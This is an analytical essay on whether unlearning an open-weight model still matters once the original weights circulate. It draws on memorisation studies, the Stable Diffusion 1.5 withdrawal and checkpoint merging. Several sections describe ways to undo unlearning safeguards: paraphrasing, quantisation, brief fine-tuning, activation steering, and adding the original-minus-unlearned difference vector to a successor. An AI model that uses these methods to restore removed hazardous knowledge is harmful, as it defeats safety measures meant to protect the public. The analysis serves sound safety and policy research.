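# Whether unlearning an open-weight model is meaningful once its original weights are public

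## Open weights, unlearning and two public checkpoints

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen data, knowledge or behaviour from an AI model that has already learned it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can replace the old version with the changed one. But anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so by the time its developer removes something, other people hold copies of the original. Whether the removal still has a point depends a good deal on what the developer wanted to remove and why.

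### Weights, checkpoints and the reach of a patch

A trained language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, and afterwards they determine what the model produces for a given input. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights. In an open-weight release, the developer posts a checkpoint for public download, usually without the training data or code, so "open source" is mostly the wrong name for it. An outsider can run and alter the model but, without the training data, cannot train it again from the start with one document left out.

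A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and the developer decides which checkpoint answers, so a repair reaches all users at once. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. After an update in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, because each copy runs without any contact with OpenAI. The developer can publish a corrected file and urge people to switch. Hugging Face can also take the old file down, and Bengio and colleagues consider such a removal a significant barrier for casual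 users. But neither step changes the copies people have already downloaded.

### What developers want to remove

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) credits Cao and Yang with coining the term "unlearning" in 2015. It says most of the early work was done with data-protection law in mind, above all the right to erasure in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The basic vocabulary dates from that period. The forget set is the training data, or the knowledge, that the developer wants to remove from the model. The retain set is the remaining training data, whose effect the developer wants to keep.

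Privacy is still a common reason for removal. Suppose a web crawler picked up a page with a private person's name, address and medical history, the page went into the training data, and the person now demands erasure. The forget set is fairly easy to define, since it is the documents that contain the record.

Another example involves copyright. A publisher discovers that a model can recite one of its novels and wants the novel removed. The forget set is again a text, but copies of a famous novel, and long quotations from it, are all over the web. A developer who deletes one e-book from the training data may leave other copies and quotations in it.

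Safety is the hardest case. A developer may find that its model could help somebody produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical and want to remove that technical knowledge, but no list of documents corresponds to it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, raise the same difficulty about bomb-making, where the developer must decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, note that knowledge in these fields is useful as well as dangerous, and that a model may combine harmless pieces into something harmful. Thorough removal could therefore also remove a fair amount of legitimate biology and chemistry.

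The private record and the hazardous knowledge require different operations. With the record, the developer wants to undo the effect of training on particular documents, which Triantafillou and colleagues prefer to call "untraining". With the hazardous knowledge, the developer has some examples and wants to remove everything of that kind, including material beyond the examples. In Triantafillou and colleagues' illustration, the developer removes two circles and a star from a training set of simple shapes. A model trained without those three still recognises the two circles, because plenty of other circles remain in the set, but it fails on the star, because few other stars do. The untraining is complete, but the model still recognises circles about as well as before. To unlearn circles altogether, the developer would have to match a model trained on no circles.

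Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified dataset and use other words, such as suppression or editing, for the rest. The distinction is useful because a test that suits one operation can give misleading results for the other. But developers and researchers still use "unlearning" for both, and a removal claim (a developer's statement that it has taken certain data, knowledge or behaviour out of a model) may refer to either.

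### Memorisation

Most training documents leave only a faint trace in a model's weights, mixed with the traces of the others rather than kept as a separate record as in a database, but some leave much more. Memorisation is the storage of training text or images in the weights so that the model can reproduce them.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorization of 200 books in 14 open-weight models. They moved a window along each book, gave the model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Long exact matches are very unlikely by chance. Even a model with a 90 per cent chance of getting each token right would get all 50 right only about 0.5 per cent of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extracted when the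 probability reached 0.1 per cent. In control runs on books from 2025, which the models could not have seen, only copyright notices and popular quotations reached that threshold.

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data, never reached 0.4 per cent coverage at the thresholds reported for it. But in Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, passages with a probability of at least 1 per cent covered about 91 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel, and passages with a probability of at least 50 per cent covered 43 per cent. The researchers got the model to write out a near-perfect copy of the whole book from only the first few words of its first chapter. The example of the novel is therefore quite realistic. An average over the collection that includes the book would not have shown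 this, because the same model had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from it.

The control runs are also relevant to how a developer should choose a forget set. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, still reproduced a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which were very likely in the training data from other sources.

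A different measure, due to Feldman and set out by Triantafillou and colleagues, compares models trained with and without a given example. For an example with input x and correct answer y, the memorisation score is

mem = Pr[f(x) = y, when the training data include the example] − Pr[f(x) = y, when they do not],

where f is the trained model and the probability runs over the randomness of training. A photograph of a cat with the label "chair" scores high, since no model would answer "chair" unless it had seen that very label. The private record is plausibly of this kind, because little else in the data would let a model work out the address. What the person wants removed is, roughly, this difference: whatever the model can say about them only because it trained on the record.

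### Exact and approximate unlearning

The same comparison gives researchers their standard for a successful removal. Call the full training set D and the forget set F. Two training runs on the same data end in slightly different weights, because the starting values and the order of examples vary, so the definitions compare distributions of models and not single models. In the version that Yoon and colleagues give, unlearning is exact when the distribution of models after unlearning is the same as the distribution that results from training on D without F from the start. A relaxed version asks only that the two lie close together. For every set S of possible models,

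Pr[retrained model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model in S] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are close to zero, nobody could reliably tell from the weights which procedure had produced them.

The simplest way to unlearn data exactly is to discard the model and train a new one on the retain set, which for leading models costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers who plan ahead have cheaper options. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes one called SISA, in which the developer splits the training data into shards, trains a submodel on each and combines their predictions. A deletion request then requires retraining only the submodel whose shard held the data. Another option is to record the training run and replay it. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged the order of the examples, the random seeds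 and the learning rates during a stretch of training, then replayed it from an earlier checkpoint with the deleted examples contributing nothing. With a random 5 per cent of the examples deleted, all 2,775,208,960 of the model's parameters matched those of a separately run reference. Replaying saves little when the deleted examples are scattered through the run, because the developer has to replay nearly all of it.

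Sharding and replay both need preparation before the original training. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a developer cannot convert a finished model such as Llama 3 405B to support them. A developer who has already released a model without this preparation can only retrain it fully or use an approximate method.

Approximate unlearning starts from the existing weights and pushes them away from the forget set. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, write the usual objective as

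L = L_forget + λ · L_retain.

Ordinary training lowers the model's error on a text, but here the first term raises the error on the forget set. The second term keeps performance on the retain set steady, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some variants penalise outputs that agree with the forget set, and others train the model on random answers. All these methods take far less compute than retraining. Researchers have proved how close such an update comes to retraining for some simpler models, but the common methods for language models have no formal guarantee, and *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) notes that researchers typically judge them by empirical tests alone.

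Even exact unlearning guarantees less than people tend to expect. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's data but with the data of many similar people. A user who supplies that person's address and demographic details might still get the model to guess correctly about their health. The developer would have met the definition of exact unlearning, but the person may well feel that nothing has changed.

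### Two checkpoints in circulation

For an open-weight model, the events run in this order:

1. The developer trains a model on data that include the private record, the novel and the hazardous material, and publishes the weights. This is the original checkpoint.
2. Other people download it. Some keep it on their own disks, some upload it to other sites, and some build products or further models on it.
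3. A deletion request, a lawsuit or a safety test leads the developer to draw up a forget set and to unlearn it, exactly or approximately.
4. The developer publishes the result, the unlearned checkpoint, and may take the original off its own page.
5. Both checkpoints are now in circulation. Anyone who has the two files can run the original alone, merge it with the unlearned one or compare them number by number.

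The third and fourth steps don't change the copies made in the second. They also don't automatically update products and models that other developers have already built on the original. Those developers have to notice the new release, decide it is worth the effort, and redo their own work on top of it.

### When the unlearned checkpoint is weak by itself

Many approximate unlearning methods suppress knowledge without erasing it, so the unlearned checkpoint often still contains it. Yoon and colleagues collect cases in which paraphrasing a question, asking it in another language or lowering the numerical precision of the weights was enough to bring back supposedly forgotten material. Xu and colleagues found that brief further training often restored it too. In experiments from *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), steering the model's internal activations also recovered unlearned knowledge,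 but the researchers tuned the steering strength on the forget set itself, so they measured a worst case.

Common tests can miss this. WMDP, a popular benchmark for hazardous knowledge, uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security, and counts a lower score as success. A model can score badly because the update removed the knowledge or because it taught the model to answer such questions badly. Similarly, a model that declines to continue the novel's first chapter passes a recitation test whether or not its weights still hold the book. TOFU, a benchmark built on invented authors, is stricter in design because it compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set, but some later papers use its questions without the comparison.

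Suppression may be avoidable, and better methods may eventually produce checkpoints in which the target knowledge is actually erased. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) traces suppression to neurons that form during unlearning and mask that knowledge. It presents a training method that discourages these neurons, and in its tests the removal held up against later retraining. Xu and colleagues consider lasting, well-targeted erasure exceptionally difficult, but they also found one case that looked like it.

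Even complete removal would not solve the problem of having two public checkpoints. Suppose the developer deletes every copy of the novel and every long quotation from it in the training data, then retrains from scratch. The new checkpoint cannot recite the book, but every copy of the original checkpoint still can.

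## The argument that removal has lost its point

Surviving copies of the original checkpoint make some removal claims false and leave others untouched. A developer who announces that it has removed some material from its model could mean any of four things, where X is whatever it wanted to take out:

- the file claim: this file no longer holds X
- the product claim: this product will not output X
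- the availability claim: X can no longer be had from our models
- the duty claim: we have met our duty concerning X

### What each claim covers

The file claim is about one set of weights, so it can be true of the new checkpoint whatever happens to older files. But it guarantees little about outputs. A retrained model could still guess the person's health in the earlier example. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training set had no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs from places like Disney World, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces a recognisable image of the character.

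The product claim can be true when the file claim is false, because a company that runs a chatbot can leave the weights alone and put a filter between the model and the user. But as Bogen and colleagues note, a filter that blocks Spiderman has to recognise him, so its makers probably trained it on pictures of him, and the system as a whole still contains Spiderman even if the model does not. With open weights, a product claim can only cover products that somebody operates, because anyone who runs the weights at home can leave the filter out.

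The availability claim covers every model the developer has ever released, so one surviving copy of the original that still produces X refutes it. For an open-weight model with copies in circulation, the claim is therefore false on the day the developer makes it, unless the original never held X because it had not memorised that particular book. The developer can make a much smaller promise by limiting the claim to the models on its own download page.

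Whether a developer can still meet a duty to remove something after the original weights are public depends on what the duty requires. Bogen and colleagues expect that suppressing outputs would not satisfy a law that requires the removal of particular training data, but might satisfy other laws. They also cite a 2019 ruling in which the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to keep certain links out of search results in the EU, but not worldwide. Google could comply even though the information stayed online. The public availability of the original weights therefore doesn't by itself show that a developer has failed in its duty.

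### The argument in premises

The argument that removal has lost its point begins with the failure of the availability claim:

1. The original checkpoint stays available.
2. Anyone who wants X can get it from the original at little extra cost.
3. The purpose of removing X is to deny it to those people.

Therefore, removal achieves nothing.

If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with a premise. Premise 2 is easier to assess in terms of effort. Let a be the effort of getting X from the version most people use, before the removal. Afterwards there are three routes. Finding and running the original takes effort b. Relearning, which means training the unlearned checkpoint further until X comes back, takes effort r. Getting X from somewhere else, such as a library or another company's model, takes effort s. Someone prepared to spend effort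 w loses access to X only if

a ≤ w < min(b, r, s).

Premise 2 means that b is barely larger than a, so almost nobody falls between the two. Both vary from person to person, and b is very large for someone who doesn't know an older version exists.

The inequality also shows that better unlearning sometimes achieves little. Casper and colleagues note that even when a model resists thousands of steps of further training, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to carry them out. Suppose a new method raises that cost to tens of thousands of dollars. It would stop someone who has only the unlearned file, but an attacker who can download the original for free would pay no more than before. And if s is low because the material is widely available online, removal would deny X to very few people even if the original had never been public.

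### Does the original stay available?

The best-documented test of premise 1 is the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its developer withdrew it, so the case shows what happens to a public original that the developer no longer offers, though it involved no unlearning.

*Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, gives the model's early history. The company Runway ML released it in October 2022, building on work with a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and using computing power from Stability AI. The training images came from LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion online images and captions curated by the nonprofit LAION. In June 2023, Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that offenders were using the model to generate child sexual abuse material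 (CSAM).

At that point researchers could still suppose that the model was combining adult pornography with innocent photographs of children. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B itself for abuse images, comparing digital fingerprints of the listed images with those of known abuse images and using similarity searches and classifiers to find further candidates. Thiel found many hundreds of known abuse images, plus new ones that outside organisations then verified. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children*, put the total at more than 3,200 suspected images. LAION took the dataset down before Thiel's report came out.

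According to O'Brien and Hadero, newer versions of Stable Diffusion made harmful content much harder to create, and Stability AI said it filtered out unsafe material before training. But other applications still included the older version, which the Stanford report called the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said so many people had the model on their own machines that "we can't take that back." Thiel's more modest aim was for legitimate platforms to stop offering the older version for download.

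Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) cites Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, who counted more than 6 million downloads in a single month, more than for any other image generator on the site. Hugging Face and Runway had received questions for the article about why the model was still there. The page disappeared at the end of August 2024, but Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down.

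Runway withdrew the model. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes the company's explanation, a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". That reason is unrelated to abuse images, but the IEEE Spectrum article treats the withdrawal as an apparent response to its authors' questions. The day after the withdrawal, LAION announced a cleaned dataset with more than 2,000 links deleted, and Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" as well.

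The withdrawal changed rather little. Civitai, another site for sharing image models, kept offering the file and hundreds of models derived from it. A community account had a copy on Hugging Face itself by 7 September 2024, and its page later showed 2.36 million downloads, without giving a period. If that is a monthly count, as on the site's individual model pages, this copy alone kept more than a third of the old traffic.

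The forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* gives some idea of the inconvenience of the removal. The user aki0327 mistook the missing page for a problem with a licence agreement and asked for access. Somebody replied that the repository no longer existed and named a mirror with the same content.

Another uploader's archive page, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, links to a file described as "exact original hash-identical". A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. A matching hash helps users who worry about getting a doctored copy. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn suggested to O'Brien and Hadero that platforms could also use hashes to track misused models, as they already do with abuse images. But the archive page also links to a version converted to lower numerical precision. The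 conversion changes the hash, so a blocklist with only the original's hash would miss that version.

The other well-documented case began in May 2025, when Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced a ban on models made to reproduce the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai gave uploaders a short period before deleting the models, and that users organised on the chat service Discord to copy them first. Some shared software that moved the models to Hugging Face in batches. Researchers at the University of Zurich recorded at least 50,000 deletions, and the reporter found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

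The files were back on a major site, but they had become harder to find. The archivists had given them names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name turned up nothing. A visitor had to know about a separate index site and enter the model's old name, old address or hash. The case also suggests a problem for developers who announce a removal in advance, since people then know which file to save.

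Bengio and colleagues judge that removal by hosting sites is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. That seems about right for the Civitai models but too generous for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where a single forum post was enough to find a copy. The difference is mostly in what the hosts tolerate. Hugging Face left an openly labelled copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in place, while the people copying the Civitai models evidently thought they had to hide them. Neither case includes a count of people who gave up looking, and download figures can't separate offenders from hobbyists.

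Availability, then, comes in degrees:

| Where the original is | What a newcomer needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own page | The model's name | Stable Diffusion 1.5 until August 2024 |
| On an openly labelled mirror | A search or a forum answer | Stable Diffusion 1.5 afterwards |
| Under a neutral name on a large site | The index site, or the file's hash | Models banned from Civitai |
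| On private disks and obscure sites | Contact with someone who has it | What Thiel's proposal would leave |

Premise 1 is true of any popular model in the sense that nobody can recall all the copies. Hosts can still move an original down this table, and how far they move it affects premise 2. A model that few people downloaded may well drop to the last row on its own.

### What using the original costs

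Stable Diffusion 1.5 is close to the best example for premise 2. The instructions on a mirror, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, show how to use the model in a few lines of code and list two desktop applications for people who don't want to write code. Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, describes the tools for running and adapting such models as one-click frameworks that anyone with a laptop can use.

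Large language models need more memory. Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised most of the first Harry Potter novel, has about 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights alone take up 140 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary home computer. A user can compress the file, with some loss of quality, or rent a suitable machine by the hour, but both options require technical knowledge.

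Whether this is an extra burden depends on what the person was doing before. The two checkpoints are normally the same size and run on the same software, so somebody who already runs the unlearned checkpoint can switch to the original by changing the one line of code that names the model. If they also want the improvements in the newer version, they may be able to merge the two files. They needed most of the hardware and skill anyway, so premise 2 is nearly right in their case.

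Someone who uses the model through a website or a phone app has to find another service that still runs the original, or start running models at home. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, a user who misses the colours and the less polished look of that older model asks whether anyone can bring it back. One reply lists mirrors, but these are not much use to the person who replies next, who asks whether they have to be installed on a computer and whether there is an online option.

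A user who gets a vague answer from an app will usually have no reason to suspect that an earlier version would have given a better one. Even a user who knows that there are several versions may not know which one contains the removed information. This makes disclosure awkward for the developer, because a detailed public notice of what it removed, and from which version, would show users where to look. If the developer removed a person's private record, a notice naming that person would defeat the purpose. If it removed hazardous knowledge, a malicious user could learn which version to keep from even a general statement that the new one has "reduced chemistry capability".

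So b is almost zero for people who run their own models and follow the news about them, but it may be prohibitive for everyone else. The argument works only if the people removal is meant to stop are in the first group.

### Whom removal is supposed to stop

Much of the harm from the private record happens without anyone looking for it. A colleague types the person's name into a chatbot to find a job title and gets a medical history. A company builds a customer-service tool on the model, and the tool inserts the person's real address into a sample letter. Neither user wanted X, so neither will seek out the original weights when X stops appearing. Premise 3 does not cover these users, who probably account for most of the problem.

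A stalker might use the old weights to find someone's address, but would have to suspect that the weights contain it and then get the model to output it. If the web page the crawler copied is still online, an ordinary search is quicker, and removing the address from the model would not have stopped the stalker even if the original weights had never been public.

Some people demand erasure for reasons other than limiting access. Bogen and colleagues observe that if the complaint is that a company used somebody's data without consent, suppressing outputs may not address it. The person wants the company to stop using the data. Switching to a checkpoint retrained without the data achieves this from then on, even if others still have the original weights.

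With the novel, premise 3 looks wrong for a different reason. A reader who wants the book for free would find a pirated e-book much easier than a 140-gigabyte language model, so in the notation above, s is already lower than b. The developer could never have kept the text from determined readers. Removal can prevent unintended reproduction, for instance when a student asks a writing assistant for the opening of a story about a boy wizard, receives several sentences from the novel, and publishes them. It can also stop the developer from distributing more copies of a model that reproduces the book, and the publisher may care about that more than about any single reader.

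The argument is strongest for hazardous knowledge, because the developer mainly wants to keep it from people who are looking for it, rather than to prevent accidental harm. The people of most concern are also willing to make an effort. Somebody who plans to produce a pathogen faces months of difficult laboratory work, and finding an old checkpoint adds perhaps an afternoon.

The continued use of Stable Diffusion 1.5 supports this argument. In late 2024, two years after its release, it was still the most popular base model among offenders dedicated to the sexual abuse of children, according to Thorn. They had not moved on to the newer, filtered versions, which produced better pictures but offered less of the material they wanted. Many used variants further trained on explicit images of adults, and some fine-tuned these on abuse images.

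Removal may still deter less committed users. Bengio and colleagues expect that many people will lack the skill or incentive to strip safeguards from an open-weight model, although highly motivated actors remain a concern. The same is probably true of finding an old version. A teenager who asks an app for a fake nude of a classmate, or someone in distress who asks about poisons, may give up when the app fails to help. The number of such people is hard to estimate, but even a modest number would be enough to disprove the claim that removal achieves nothing.

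### Marginal risk

A developer may accept all this and still doubt that the remaining benefit is worth the damage to the model. Unlearning chemistry or biology costs legitimate users something, and Bogen and colleagues warn that it can change answers to seemingly unrelated questions. The usual tool for weighing such a decision is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If P is everything already public and N is the new release, then

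marginal risk of N = R(P and N) − R(P),

where R is the total risk to society. For a developer deciding whether to unlearn X, the relevant quantity is a close relative of this one:

benefit of removal = R(P and N with X) − R(P and N without X).

The original checkpoint is part of P in both terms. The argument that removal is pointless amounts to the claim that the difference is zero.

There is a reasonable case for measuring a successor model's risk against what is already public. If an attacker who used the successor would otherwise have used the original checkpoint and done equally well, the successor did not cause the attack. A developer who counts that attack will overestimate the benefit of unlearning, and may remove useful chemistry knowledge for no gain in safety. The same reasoning applies to information outside AI models. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model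 trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them effectively when the researchers gave it a text containing the answer.

Researchers can estimate the difference with an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with a model and another attempts it with a baseline such as ordinary internet access. For an unlearned release, a fair baseline would let participants look for the original checkpoint themselves. If researchers supplied the checkpoint, the study would measure something else, because participants would not have to find it. Removal would probably make no difference for a specialist who finds the file in ten minutes, but it might make a large difference for a novice who never learns that the file exists.

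A new model that contains X may also be more dangerous than an old one that does. If the new model is better at planning, correcting its user's mistakes or using laboratory software, it can make the same dangerous fact more useful to an attacker. R(P and N with X) is then higher than R(P), even if the attacker already has the original model.

Marginal comparisons can also make a harm look small when the baseline is large. Thorn found that photorealistic AI-generated images made up a roughly stable share, only about 1 per cent, of the abuse files in a sample of offender communities. That addition looks small by count, but over the same period the proportion of the AI-generated images that looked photorealistic rose from about 66 to 82.8 per cent. Photorealistic images make it harder for investigators to identify real children who are in danger. Bengio and colleagues accordingly call estimates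 of how a release changes risk complex and dependent on context.

A more fundamental objection is that each release can be used to justify the next. A company might publish a model that contains certain knowledge, then decline a year later to remove that knowledge from the successor because it is already public. A competitor could then cite both models as precedent. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound into a substantial total even when each looks acceptable by itself. If a regulator allows any release that raises risk by less than 5 per cent, ten successive releases that each raise it by 4 per cent would all be allowed, but together they would raise risk by about 48 per cent (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48).

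The reasoning is especially weak when the developer created the baseline itself. It would be odd for a firm that had polluted a river to argue that its next discharge is harmless because the river is already dirty. Even if the next discharge did no further harm, the firm would still be responsible for the existing pollution.

The baseline can also change if hosts withdraw the original. The IEEE Spectrum article urges platforms to drop any model known to have CSAM in its training data, and to refuse to host it again until somebody has rebuilt it without that material. This policy is much easier to adopt when hosts can send ordinary users to a clean replacement. While every successor still contains X, a host gains little by withdrawing the original. If the developer refuses to clean the successor because the original is available, and hosts keep the original because the successor is no better,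 each has a sound argument for its own choice, but together they keep X easy to get.

Marginal risk is therefore the right measure for a developer who has already released the original model and wants to know whether unlearning will help today. That developer should compare the future with unlearning to the future without it, with the original public in both. Judging whether the original release was acceptable, or whether a series of releases has gone too far, instead requires a fixed baseline, such as the level of risk before the first release.

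## What merging or interpolating the two checkpoints does

Anyone who has both files can also combine them. Merging is the general name for methods that turn the weights of two or more checkpoints into one model. The simplest of these is interpolation, a weighted average of the two files, parameter by parameter:

mixture = (1 − a) × unlearned + a × original.

The number a is the original's share of the mixture. At a = 0 the mixture is the unlearned checkpoint, and at a = 1 it is the original. Someone who only wants X has no reason to merge, because they can use the original, which still has X. Merging is useful when the unlearned checkpoint, or a later version of it, has improvements that the original lacks.

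### Adding the difference vector to a successor

Suppose the developer goes on training the unlearned checkpoint until it writes better code and makes fewer mistakes in long tasks. If d is the resulting change in the weights, then

successor = unlearned + d.

The difference vector is the original minus the unlearned checkpoint, again parameter by parameter. Adding it to the successor gives

successor + (original − unlearned) = original + d,

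because the unlearned weights cancel. On paper, this is the original with all the later improvements and with X still in it. The case for keeping X out of a more capable successor is weaker if outsiders can put it back so easily.

The algebra only covers the weights, though, not the model's behaviour. The developer fitted d to the unlearned checkpoint, so the same change might do less for the original or damage it. If d includes further unlearning, adding it to the original could also suppress X again.

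The sum needs three files as well. A developer may unlearn and improve the model in a single release, and outsiders then have only the original and the successor. The difference between those two contains the unlearning and the improvements together, and subtraction can't separate them. Outsiders can still interpolate. With v for the difference vector, the mixture is

(1 − a) × successor + a × original = original + (1 − a) × (d − v),

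so at a = 0.5 it has half of the improvements and half of the unlearning. Whether half is enough of either depends on how behaviour changes along the line.

Merging is hardly worth the trouble for a single fact, because a user can ask the original model and paste its answer into a prompt for the successor. This would probably work well, as it did with the supplied text in the experiment that Casper and colleagues describe. Merging would help more with a capability too diffuse to paste into a prompt, such as fluency in a language.

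### How recall changes along the line

Take a harmless fact, the birthplace of a fictional novelist. The original checkpoint recalls it and the unlearned one almost never does. Suppose that a single weight w controls the recall, and that w is −1 in the unlearned checkpoint and +1 in the original. In a mixture, w = 2a − 1. Let the chance of a correct answer be the logistic function of three times that weight:

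P = 1 / (1 + e^(−3w)).

The chance of recovering the fact then rises as the merged model gets closer to the original, from about 5 per cent at a = 0 to 18 per cent at a = 0.25, 50 per cent at a = 0.5, 82 per cent at a = 0.75 and 95 per cent at a = 1.

Real curves may be less gradual than this, because a model spreads a fact over many weights that interact. If the 3 in the formula were 30, for example, the chance would be almost zero at a = 0.25 and almost 100 per cent at a = 0.75. The jump can also come much earlier or later than the midpoint.

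Pandey's *Cheap Forgetting* measured an abrupt drop in recall under interpolation. Pandey fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on text with 100 planted 16-digit numbers, then interpolated between the result and the base model, which had not been trained on them. The fine-tuned model reproduced 97 per cent of the numbers, and the halfway mixture reproduced none. The drop is probably abrupt partly because a number only counts if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time will produce all sixteen less than 3 per cent of the time.

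Pandey's base model had nothing to unlearn, so the experiment only resembles the case with two public checkpoints. Few published studies measure what happens along the line between an original language model and its unlearned version. The most direct is Cheng and Amiri's *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026), which used common approximate unlearning methods and MUSE, a benchmark in which the model must unlearn books or news articles. Cheng and Amiri moved in small steps from the original towards the unlearned checkpoint. The models could behave much like the original for much of the way, and strong forgetting began only past a threshold. The models stopped reciting the text before they lost the ability to answer questions about it.

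As the original's share of the mixture grows, the model should regain the content before the wording. With the novel, it could answer questions about the plot before it could reproduce the first chapter. If that pattern is general, merging is more of a problem for hazardous knowledge, where the content matters, than for copyright complaints about verbatim reproduction.

### Averaging as a repair

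Unlearning often damages skills that developers wanted to keep, and they can use interpolation to try to restore them. In *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked with CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions. In one experiment, they made it forget the airplanes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They first trained it against the airplane pictures, then trained it on the other nine classes to restore what it had lost on those. Its general skill was still poor, so they finally averaged its weights with the original model's.

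They also tried different shares. The formula in the paper attaches the share to the unlearned weights, but accuracy climbs towards the original's as the share grows, so it must in fact be the original's share:

| Original's share | Airplanes in CIFAR-10 | Other CIFAR-10 classes | ImageNet, a large general collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 22.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 27.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 42.7% | 22.4% |
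| 0.65 | 8.8% | 63.2% | 41.2% |
| 0.7 | 12.8% | 66.7% | 43.5% |
| 0.9 | 68.8% | 78.7% | 60.5% |
| 1 (the original) | 69.2% | 64.4% | 62.3% |

As the original model's share of the mixture increased, general accuracy recovered well before airplane recognition did. At a share of 0.7, the mixture had regained about 70 per cent of the original's accuracy on ImageNet, but it recognised airplanes barely more often than guessing among ten classes would. Airplane recognition returned almost completely between 0.7 and 0.9. A developer can use this gap to repair a model without undoing the removal, provided that they test for both.

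The removal was also narrow. At a share of 0.65, the model still recognised 45.7 per cent of the airplanes in ImageNet, compared with 51.9 per cent for the original, so a developer would be wrong to announce that it had forgotten airplanes. Zhang and colleagues intended this, since they aimed to make the model forget one group of pictures and keep similar ones.

In CLIP, the removed class did not return until the original made up most of the mixture, whereas Cheng and Amiri's language models could retain the removed material over much of the line between the checkpoints. A general effect of merging may explain the difference. *Fuse to Forget* (2023) reported that when two language models merge, shared knowledge tends to survive and knowledge that only one model has tends to fade. Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual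 Learning*, found the same in image classifiers. They trained one model to rely on small coloured patches and another to rely on patches of noise. Each scored above 98.5 per cent with its own patch, but that accuracy fell quickly as the mixture moved towards the other model. Accuracy on ordinary pictures, which both had learned, held steady or rose slightly.

If unlearning has erased X, only the original checkpoint contains it, and a mixture of the two should lose it quickly. If unlearning has merely suppressed X, both checkpoints contain it, but only the unlearned one contains the suppression. Averaging them would then weaken the suppression and make X accessible again. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on an original model and its unlearned version. It fits the CLIP result, because the unlearned end of that line had lost nearly everything, including almost all of its ImageNet accuracy.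 It would also mean that suppression, the weaker kind of unlearning, is easier to undo by merging than erasure is.

### Whether the mixture works at all

The average of two networks chosen at random is usually useless. Researchers call two checkpoints linearly mode connected if the models on the straight line between them work about as well as the two ends. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) defines this through the error barrier, the largest rise in error along the way. If E(a) is the error of the mixture with share a, one common version is

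barrier = max over a of [E(a) − (1 − a) × E(0) − a × E(1)].

If both checkpoints get 10 per cent of questions wrong and the model halfway between them gets 60 per cent wrong, the barrier is at least 50 percentage points. Linearly connected checkpoints have a barrier of about zero.

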